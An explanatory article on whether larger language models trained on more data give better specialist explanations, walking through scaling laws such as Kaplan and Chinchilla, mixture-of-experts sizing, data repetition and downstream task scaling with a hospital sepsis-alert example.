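# Do larger language models trained on more data give better specialist explanations? The evidence from scaling laws and expert evaluation

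## What are model size, training data and a good explanation?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to how the average prediction error falls as model size and training data increase. Doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and scientists also want explanations that a specialist in their field would accept. It is much less clear whether increasing model size and training data improves these explanations too.

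Suppose a hospital wants a model that reads the first two hours of an emergency patient's record and explains why that patient is or is not at risk of sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection goes out of control and damages its own organs. *Clinically Interpretable Sepsis Early Warning via LLM-Guided Simulation of Temporal Physiological Dynamics* (2026) notes that some studies have found that each hour's delay in giving antibiotics measurably raises the risk of death. The hospital is choosing between two models, and one vendor says its model is ten times larger than the other. Whether the hospital should expect better explanations from the larger model depends on what the vendor counted as size and what the hospital means by better.

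### Parameters, tokens and training

"Model size" usually means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of Google DeepMind models that range from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters. The largest model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion. Both companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count.

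Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemma 4 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits numbers into single digits, so a heart rate of 118 becomes three tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, its 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion.

Two datasets with the same number of tokens can contain very different amounts of medical text. They can also have different cutoff dates. Google's training data for Gemma 4 stops at January 2025, so it doesn't include any sepsis guideline published after that, however many parameters the model has.

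Training happens in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. After this has been repeated over trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text. The pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, so a lower loss is better.

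Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and decline some requests. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each of several areas, such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned from high-quality examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards better answers. A single final model then learned to imitate all the specialists. Google included examples that encourage Gemma 4 to hedge and to base its statements on the text it is given, in order to reduce invented facts. Hospital staff would notice the effects of that kind of training in every explanation they read, but they couldn't infer them from the model's parameter count.

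Training compute, the total arithmetic that training takes, combines size and data in one figure. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, build up the usual estimate in steps. Running one token forward through the model costs about two operations for each parameter in use. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again, so four. That makes six per parameter per token:

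training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which corresponds to roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. This is about 6% lower than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ given by a more detailed count that allows for the length of the training texts. The estimate is good enough for most purposes, but it can be the same for a big model trained on little data and a small model trained on a lot, because doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the number of operations.

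### Ten times larger by which count?

The words "in use" in that formula matter because many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its large blocks with many smaller parallel ones, which engineers call experts, although they have nothing to do with human specialists. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the best few, and the model adds together their weighted outputs. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a model with 128 experts that uses four for each token. Such a model therefore has two sizes, its total parameter count and its active count, which is the number of parameters used for each token.

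Which of two models is larger can depend on whether you count total parameters or only active ones, meaning those used to process each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters in total and 13 billion active. The largest Gemma 4 model is dense, so all 31 billion of its parameters are active. The DeepSeek model is therefore about nine times larger by total parameters but has fewer than half as many active ones.

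Total and active parameter counts can rank two models in the same order but give different size ratios. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many total parameters as V4-Flash but 3.8 times as many active ones (49 billion against 13 billion). By the formula above, its pretraining compute is about 3.9 times Flash's.

Both the total and active parameter counts matter for the hospital's hardware. Gemma 4 also comes in a mixture-of-experts version with 26 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active. Uncompressed, it takes up 52 gigabytes of memory because every expert must be loaded, but it runs almost as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, according to Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*.

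There is no agreed way to convert a mixture-of-experts model's size into the size of a dense model with the same ability. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) offers some evidence from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal state. On a test of truth, two mixture-of-experts models performed like related dense models with parameter counts between their own active and total counts, but closer to the total. This result covers only two models and one narrow measure, and what a probe can extract from a model may differ from what the model can explain.

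Model sizes can also be hard to compare for other reasons. Gemma 4's smallest model has 5 billion parameters, but Google advertises 2.3 billion "effective" ones, which excludes a large set of look-up tables. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists two active parameter counts for a single model, 8 billion and 16 billion. "DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max" is V4-Pro set to reason for as long as it can before answering, though the name suggests a bigger model. For proprietary models, the hospital may have no figure to check. Google's report includes a table of leading models' sizes, in which the entry for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a dash.

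### Five meanings of "a better explanation"

We also need to define "better". Imagine a woman of 72 with a temperature of 38.6°C, a heart rate of 118, a breathing rate of 24, a systolic blood pressure of 98 and a blood lactate of 3.1 millimoles per litre (high lactate is a sign that too little blood is reaching the tissues). Both models correctly classify her as at high risk of sepsis, so only their reasons are left to compare.

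An explanation is correct if its statements about the patient and about medicine are true. It is complete if it contains enough to support the conclusion. "She is elderly and has a fever" is correct but far from complete. For *T-FIX*, a test of explanations in medicine, psychology and cosmology, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to comment on statements like this one. The reviewers on the sepsis task accepted that advanced age is a risk factor but wanted the clinical threshold, 65, to be stated. They also pointed out that a fever alone does not meet the standard criteria for body-wide inflammation, which require at least two abnormal signs. The explanation mentions only one of this patient's three abnormal signs.

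Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is correct. Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that persuades a layperson, while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. If one of the models wrote that a patient's raised platelet count pointed to organ failure, her family might well believe it, but a doctor would know that low platelets, not high ones, raise the usual organ-failure score.

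Expert alignment is how far an explanation relies on the considerations a specialist would use. For sepsis, Havaldar and colleagues had clinicians vet a list of nine, including an age of 65 or over, a lactate of at least 2, and a heart rate at least equal to the systolic blood pressure. An explanation based on those would suit this patient well. One that focused on her demeanour could be entirely accurate and still score poorly, because clinicians give demeanour little weight. However, the list only approximates a clinician's judgement, and the reviewers noted that real diagnosis is more flexible than fixed thresholds.

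The last meaning, faithfulness, is the hardest to see from outside. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the model's answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this from a looser use, in which some researchers call a text unfaithful when it misreports the material the model was given. A model that wrote "lactate 4.1" for this patient would be unfaithful in the looser sense, but it is plainer to call that statement incorrect.

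Now suppose the larger model cites the patient's lactate, breathing rate and blood pressure, each with the proper threshold. The explanation is correct and reasonably complete, a doctor finds it convincing, and it matches the clinicians' list. Then somebody in the hospital's IT department edits the record. With the lactate changed to a healthy 1.0, the model still answers "high risk". With the lactate entry deleted altogether, the answer flips. What seems to have moved the model was that someone had ordered the test, which a doctor tends to do when she already suspects sepsis. The explanation passes on four counts and fails on faithfulness, and the doctor has received her own suspicion back as if it were a second opinion. (One edited record is suggestive and no more. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that language models can change their answers over something as small as a missing comma.)

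There is some evidence for this worry, but it is mixed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports on a hospital prediction model that was not a language model. Under one definition of sepsis, a common measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk fell to 0.75 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. But a second measure of accuracy rose, and counting only predictions made before orders for blood cultures and antibiotics made little or no difference.

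An explanation can also be faithful but medically wrong. If the platelet count really did drive the model's answer, the explanation that cited it was an example. This may be the more useful of the two failures, since a doctor who reads the explanation can see the mistake and discount the alert.

How much the hospital should care about faithfulness probably depends on how its doctors use the explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for the doctor to weigh. On that view, an unfaithful explanation could still help by directing her to the right laboratory values. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the first suggestion. A doctor who checks every stated reason against the chart doesn't need faithfulness for that patient, but she does need it if she uses explanations to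 decide how far to trust the next alert.

### Three steps from size to explanation

To get from "ten times larger" to "explains sepsis better", the hospital has to make three inferences.

1. More parameters and more training data give a lower pretraining loss. This is the step that scaling laws describe. The loss is an average over text of every kind, of which notes on sepsis are a tiny part.
2. A lower loss gives better scores on tasks, such as saying which patients will develop sepsis. Post-training comes in between, and so does the time the model spends reasoning before it answers.
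3. Better task scores give explanations that specialists rate more highly. The two models above gave the same right answer, so a task score could not have separated them, however far apart their reasons were.

Even if model size has a correlation of 0.7 with task scores across some set of models, and task scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the quality of explanations, size and the quality of explanations could still be uncorrelated. Studies that directly measure how the quality of explanations varies with size are therefore better evidence than several encouraging results about the two separate steps.

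Faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer, is not part of this chain and needs separate testing, even for a model whose explanations satisfy every specialist. Specialists can judge whether an explanation is correct, complete, convincing and in line with good practice, but they cannot tell from the text whether it is faithful. Researchers cannot observe the process directly either, so they rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that the results of these tests can vary from one task or model to the next.

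## What do scaling laws predict from size and data?

Scaling laws cover only the first of the hospital's three inferences, that more parameters and more data lead to a lower pretraining loss. To measure the loss, researchers run a model on text it has not trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. In the sentence "The doctor prescribed broad-spectrum antibiotics," for example, if "antibiotics" is a single token, a model that gave it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on it, while a model that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens. An average of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, roughly as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

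### The first power laws

The best-known early laws come from OpenAI, where Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. As long as there was plenty of data, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Here, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Under a similar law for data, each doubling of the tokens multiplies it by about 0.94. The trends were smooth over several orders of magnitude, and the loss hardly depended on whether a model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

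Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of a growing compute budget should go into making the model larger. With ten times the compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times as large but training it on only 1.8 times as much text. For a while developers did roughly that. OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion) were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

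### Chinchilla

Two years later a DeepMind team came to a different conclusion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance of size and data in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and looked up which run had reached the lowest loss for each amount of compute. Next, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. The losses traced a valley, because a model that is too small can't make full use of the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget after too few tokens. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the results:

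L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The size term, A/N^a, is the error from having a limited number of parameters, and the data term, B/D^b, is the error from training on a limited number of tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can tell from the start of a medical note whether the next word will be "Smith" or "Jones". The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

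All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should increase in roughly equal proportion, so a model trained with ten times the compute should have about 3.2 times as many of each. The usual rule of thumb drawn from this is 20 training tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the two teams' disagreement to the earlier team's training schedule and the small size of most of its models. The schedule was the same length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Later analyses traced part of the disagreement to whether the parameter count includes the vocabulary look-up table, which makes up a large share of a small model.

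The DeepMind team then tested its prediction by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of Gopher, using the same amount of compute. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower prediction error than Gopher on every part of a large and varied collection of texts. The team cautioned that Chinchilla, with four times as much training text, was more likely to have been trained on the test passages.

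### Three models compared

The formula lets us compare very different models. The third model below has the size and training data of Meta's Llama 3 8B. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Llama 3 8B as an example of a model trained on far more tokens per parameter than the rule of thumb, at roughly 1,900.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
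| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Small model, long training | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |

Predicted loss depends on both parameter count and the amount of training data. The largest model has the highest predicted loss, and the model with the most data doesn't have the lowest. Gopher is 35 times larger than the 8-billion-parameter model but has a higher predicted loss, because most of its avoidable error comes from too little training text.

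The same arithmetic shows diminishing returns. If a model ten times larger than Chinchilla were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the predicted loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.89, or about 2%. Even with unlimited parameters it would be 1.85, because the data term would not change. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents a and b are both about one-third. If so, halving the size term takes eight times the parameters, and halving the whole gap between the loss and E takes 64 times the compute.

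A 2% fall in loss may be more important than it sounds, because most of the loss is irreducible and going from 1.94 to 1.89 removes about 18% of the rest. The formula can't predict whether anyone would notice the difference in the model's answers.

### How far can we trust the numbers?

The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours and positions of the dots in one of the original charts and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original values differed because the DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, as members of that team confirmed. The original paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

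The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods and the way it had trained Chinchilla. The refit gives about 20, which supports the team's original advice. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that it was also unclear how the original team had counted parameters. The possible counts differ by up to 15%, but the best ratio stays close to 20 tokens per parameter with all of them.

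The refitted constants change the ranking of our three models. With unrounded exponents, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher, 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.02 for the small model, which drops from a close second to last. The ranking is fragile with either set of constants, because all three models lie outside the range of the original experiments. The small model lies furthest outside, with 30 times as many tokens as any run used in the fit.

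There is also some doubt about the shape of the formula. Because it simply adds a size term to a data term, it implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this at Meta on two large sets of training runs and found that size and data reinforce each other: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the formula allows. The errors were largest where size and data were most out of balance, which is just where an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 trillion tokens sits. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a further power, k:

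L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

On the largest runs, which were far larger than those used for fitting, the Chinchilla formula was off by an average of 2.5% in one set and 5.2% in the other. The new formula reduced the average error to 0.7% in the second set but hardly improved it in the first. The predicted losses of our three models differ by only about 3%, so I would not use the Chinchilla formula to rank them.

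Even with the right formula, the data may not determine the constants precisely. For four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard method. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

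The best balance between size and data is also uncertain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, the original team's formula gave a best size of 40 billion parameters on one collection of web text, while the team's valley method gave 73 billion on another. However, missing the optimum wastes little compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the valley method, applied to Meta's published Llama 3 experiments, overestimates the best number of tokens by about 60%. A developer who followed that estimate would waste only about 6.5% of the training compute.

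### Why developers train small models for so long

The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. The developer pays for every token the model reads or writes, and that cost is proportional to the parameter count, so an 8-billion-parameter model costs about a ninth as much to run as Chinchilla. By the usual estimate, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, against 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The compute saved in use offsets the extra training after about 1.1 trillion tokens, which a popular service could process fairly quickly. The smaller model also fits on cheaper hardware. Its loss is slightly higher, by 0.01 on the original constants or 0.05 on the refitted ones.

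Developers call this overtraining, but the term doesn't mean that anything went wrong. *Training tokens per parameter*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists 286 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 2-7B in 2023 and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B in 2024. Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B had only 39. Czech and colleagues likewise note that developers often still train the largest models in a family close to the compute-optimal point.

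According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown about 3.1-fold a year since 2022. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 670 training tokens per active parameter but only 21 per total parameter. Whether it is heavily overtrained or almost exactly on the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter therefore depends on which parameters are counted.

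Overtraining can also help when a model can make several attempts at a problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, counted a problem as solved if any one of k attempts was right. A smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute to run it. Using 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, they found that the best use of compute shifts to much smaller models trained for much longer. This remained true after further training on example answers, although the overtrained models were harder to adapt. The result fits mathematics or coding, where a program can often check which attempt succeeded. A doctor who reads only one explanation of a sepsis alert doesn't benefit from a better one that the model might have written on another attempt.

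### Repeated and low-quality data

In the Chinchilla formula, D is the number of training tokens, and repeated tokens count as if they were new. That was reasonable for the original experiments, in which no model completed even one pass through its dataset. It is less reasonable now that developers increasingly reuse text, and especially for specialist fields, where good text may be scarce.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models for several epochs, or passes through the same data, and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss. If two passes through a billion tokens do as well as one pass through 1.9 billion, a repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one. They found values between 0.87 and 1.02 for a second pass, so training on the same text twice is nearly as good as having twice as much text. The value falls with further passes. Repeated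 tokens were worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after four or five passes in models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models with 300.

When the amount of text was fixed, larger models reached their lowest loss after fewer passes over it. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass. The Chinchilla formula can't predict this, because a larger D always lowers the loss it predicts. These models were small by current standards, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large ones. But if a vendor has made its model ten times larger without adding any new medical text, the hospital shouldn't assume that the larger model will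 learn much more from the old text.

The order in which the developer repeats the data also affects the loss. With the same number of parameters, tokens and passes, training on one portion several times before moving on to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

Data quality is harder to put into a formula than quantity. D counts only tokens, so a trillion tokens of duplicated advertisements give the same D as a trillion tokens of textbooks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore distinguishes raw tokens from the useful information in them, which filtering, synthetic text and the mixture of sources can all change. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a DeepSeek study in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. *InfoLaw* (2026) tries to build a scaling law that weights data by quality and accounts for repetition, but no standard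 measure of quality exists to replace D.

The constants also depend on which text researchers use. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports a fitted E of 1.86 for Wikipedia and 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. E is probably lower for Cosmopedia because machine-written text is more predictable, and the difference is little evidence of which data makes the better model. Loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. The hospital could compare pretraining losses quoted by its two vendors only if both vendors had used the same test text and a common unit, such as loss per byte.

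### What an average leaves out

A model can fail in a specialist field with little effect on its average loss. Suppose one token in a thousand comes from clinical notes. A rise of 1.0 in the model's loss on those notes would be a serious problem for anyone using it in a hospital, but it would raise the overall loss by only 0.001, too little to show in the rounded figures in the table above.

Loss falls at different rates on different kinds of text. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 small models on three datasets and measured their loss separately on several groups of exam questions. The results are mostly encouraging for specialist fields. With a dataset rich in academic and legal documents, loss on humanities questions, which include law, was initially 29% higher than on science and engineering questions, but the gap shrank to within 5% as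 compute grew a hundredfold. With filtered web text, it shrank only from 21% to 12%. Loss also fell on every variety of English tested, but while Canadian English caught up somewhat with American English, Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind. Average loss would therefore be a poor guide to how well a model handles, for example, the notes of a hospital in Lagos.

The loss also doesn't directly measure truth. A model lowers its loss by predicting what people wrote, so if many pages repeat an out-of-date sepsis guideline, the model learns to repeat it too. Truthfulness can still improve as the loss falls. Chinchilla, which had a lower loss than Gopher, answered more questions correctly on a test of common misconceptions. But other qualities may not improve. When Hoffmann and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on text from both models, the average scores were almost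 the same, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher.

Scaling laws are even less useful for predicting helpfulness, because they describe a model before any post-training. Given the start of a patient's record, a model with a very low loss might continue the record instead of explaining it.

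## Does a lower loss mean better answers on a task?

Models with a lower loss usually score higher on tasks, but how much higher depends on the task and the training text, and on some tasks scores stay flat or fall. The second of the hospital's three inferences is that a lower loss means better answers. A downstream scaling law is a formula that predicts task scores from a model's loss, size, data or compute. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers.

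### Turning loss into a score

The usual method has two steps. Researchers first predict the loss from the number of parameters and training tokens, using a formula like Chinchilla's. Then they fit a second formula that converts the loss into a score:

y = a exp(c x) + b

Here y is the score, such as accuracy (the share of questions the model answers correctly), and x is the model's loss on validation text, which is kept out of training. Researchers estimate the constants a, b and c by fitting the formula to results from models already tested. If y is accuracy, c is negative, so the score rises as the loss falls. b is the score of a very poor model, such as 0.25 for guessing among four options. Together, a and c determine how quickly the score rises above b.

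The predicted improvement on a task depends heavily on the value of c. A model ten times larger than Chinchilla is predicted to have a loss of 1.89, down from 1.94. If Chinchilla gets half of a set of four-option questions right, the larger model should get about 53% right if c is −2, and about 66% if c is −10. Researchers can learn c only by testing models on the task, because the loss formula contains no information about it.

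The strongest evidence for the method comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three large text collections. After fitting both formulas to smaller models, they predicted the average error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter models on 17 tasks, one of which consists of questions about biomedical research. The experiments behind each prediction took a twentieth of the compute needed to train the large model. In relative terms, the predicted error rate was within 0.05% of the true one for the model trained on the RedPajama collection, and off by 0.14% and 2.9% for the models trained on the other two.

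These predictions were less reliable than the 0.05% gap suggests. When the team left the largest of the smaller models out of the second fit, the gap grew to 10.6%. Predictions for single tasks were also much worse than for the average, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short description, the predicted error rate was off by about 80% for two of the three collections and by 26% for the third. The hospital needs a prediction for one task, so the accuracy of the average is of little use to it.

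Gadre and colleagues also chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which a model with only 154 million parameters beat guessing by at least ten percentage points. They tested models straight after pretraining, whereas the hospital would buy one that had also had post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on how far compute predicts benchmark scores, notes that post-training can change scores substantially while pretraining compute stays the same.

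### Equal loss, equal scores?

The two-step method relies on the loss capturing most of what size and data contribute to a score. Good evidence supports this for models trained on the same text. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on one mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on 12 benchmarks repeatedly during training. On each benchmark, the three models' scores followed the same curve when plotted against loss. The scores of another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters, largely did so too.

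If that holds generally, size helps by lowering the loss, and a small model trained longer to the same loss should do just as well. Du and colleagues point to Meta's LLaMA-13B, which beat GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, although GPT-3 has 13 times as many parameters. They attribute this to more training tokens and better filtering of the text.

Some evidence suggests that model size also affects task performance independently of loss. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better on tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. The models in that paper were close to their minimum loss, where the losses are almost identical. Du and colleagues' models were further from that point, which may explain why the two results differ.

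Loss is a reliable guide to how well models answer questions only if the models learned from the same text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) measured how loss on general text related to loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They used over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and changed one ingredient of the training at a time. Changing the training text shifted the relationship a great deal. Changing the model's size or the optimizer settings made almost no difference, and even a radically different model design had little effect.

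Two of their models had the same average loss on general text but very different losses on exam questions. Both had the same design, 417 million parameters and an average loss of 3.58 across five general text collections. One was trained on web pages selected for their educational value, the other on C4, a broader collection of web pages. Their losses on the correct answers to HellaSwag questions were similar, at 3.02 for the first model and 2.95 for the C4 model. On MMLU, whose exam questions include medicine and law, the first model's loss was 2.24 and the C4 model's was 5.33. These were very small models, and a lower loss on the correct answer doesn't always mean that the model picks it.

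The hospital's two vendors almost certainly used different training text and different post-training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied 18 reasoning models that differed in roughly the same way. The models came from six families and had 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers ranked them by loss on ordinary web text and by their scores on six difficult benchmarks. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, it was 0.25.

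They got much better results, an average correlation of 0.81, by having each model process worked solutions to the benchmark problems. At each token of a solution they recorded, for example, whether the token was among the model's top choices and how uncertain the model was. They then combined 80 such measures into one score. So a model's predictions do contain a lot of information about its ability on a task, but averaging over ordinary text loses most of it. (The "expert" solutions in this experiment came from three other language models, not from human specialists.)

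Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Capability Salience Vector* that some tokens are much more informative about a given ability than others. In a note on our sepsis patient, predicting "pressure" after "blood" takes far less medical knowledge than predicting the diagnosis. The team learned a weight for each token from the results of more than 50 open-weight models and used these weights to predict benchmark scores, with a typical error of about three percentage points.

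### Eighteen tasks out of 46

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines Gadre and colleagues' results on all 46 tasks, including those the original team left out of its average. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 (39%).

Scores on the other 28 tasks failed to improve smoothly, in five different ways. On some tasks, scores got worse as the loss fell (inverse scaling) or changed direction along the way (nonmonotonic scaling). On others, scores were too noisy to follow a clear curve or showed no trend. On the rest, scores stayed low and then rose suddenly, which Lourie and colleagues call breakthrough scaling.

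The 39% applies to fairly small models, with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Many of the 46 tasks were too hard for them, and a model that is guessing will get flat or noisy scores whatever its loss. Larger models might show a trend on some of these tasks, but scaling laws are meant to predict a large model's performance from small ones, and a trend that appears only in larger models wouldn't help with that.

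Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can change which training text looks better. They took models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on either C4 or RedPajama and compared their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. They made the comparison twice with the same models and answers, changing only the text used to measure loss. At the same loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models, but at the same loss on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored higher.

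This is probably because C4 consists mostly of ordinary English web pages, while RedPajama includes a lot of code. A model trained on C4 therefore has a high loss on code even when it is good at English. A RedPajama model with the same loss on code is usually weaker overall. The effect was smaller on HellaSwag. The two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when it was measured on code.

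One remedy is to measure loss on many validation texts. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that an accurate formula for converting losses into benchmark scores needed more than 200 such texts. A vendor's single "validation loss" figure provides far less information than that formula needed.

Even with the same validation text, the same task can scale differently in two studies. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of another project, DataDecide, on ten tasks that both had used. Three of them behaved differently:

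| Task | Gadre and colleagues' models | DataDecide models |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Scores change direction as loss falls | Clean, predictable improvement |
| BoolQ | Improvement visible | No visible trend |
| MMLU | Improvement | Improvement, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

The BoolQ result arose because the DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. For CommonsenseQA, the two projects had used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. Lourie and colleagues had to exclude another task because one version of the testing software contained a faulty answer key. Any of these details could affect whether a statement such as "our larger model scores better on medical questions" is true, but none of them would appear in it.

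### Abilities that appear suddenly

The sudden rises that Lourie and colleagues counted were already known as emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extending the trend from smaller models.

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models of all three sizes scored about that until their loss fell to around 2.2, after which scores began to climb. Results from models with a loss above 2.2 would have given no reason to expect the next model to do better than guessing.

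In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with a probability of 0.8, it gets the whole answer right about 1% of the time. At 0.9 the figure is 12%, at 0.95 it is 36%, and at 0.99 it is 82%. The model improves gradually, but its score appears to jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* shows the same contrast in published results, where jumps in accuracy became smooth curves once researchers measured token probabilities instead.

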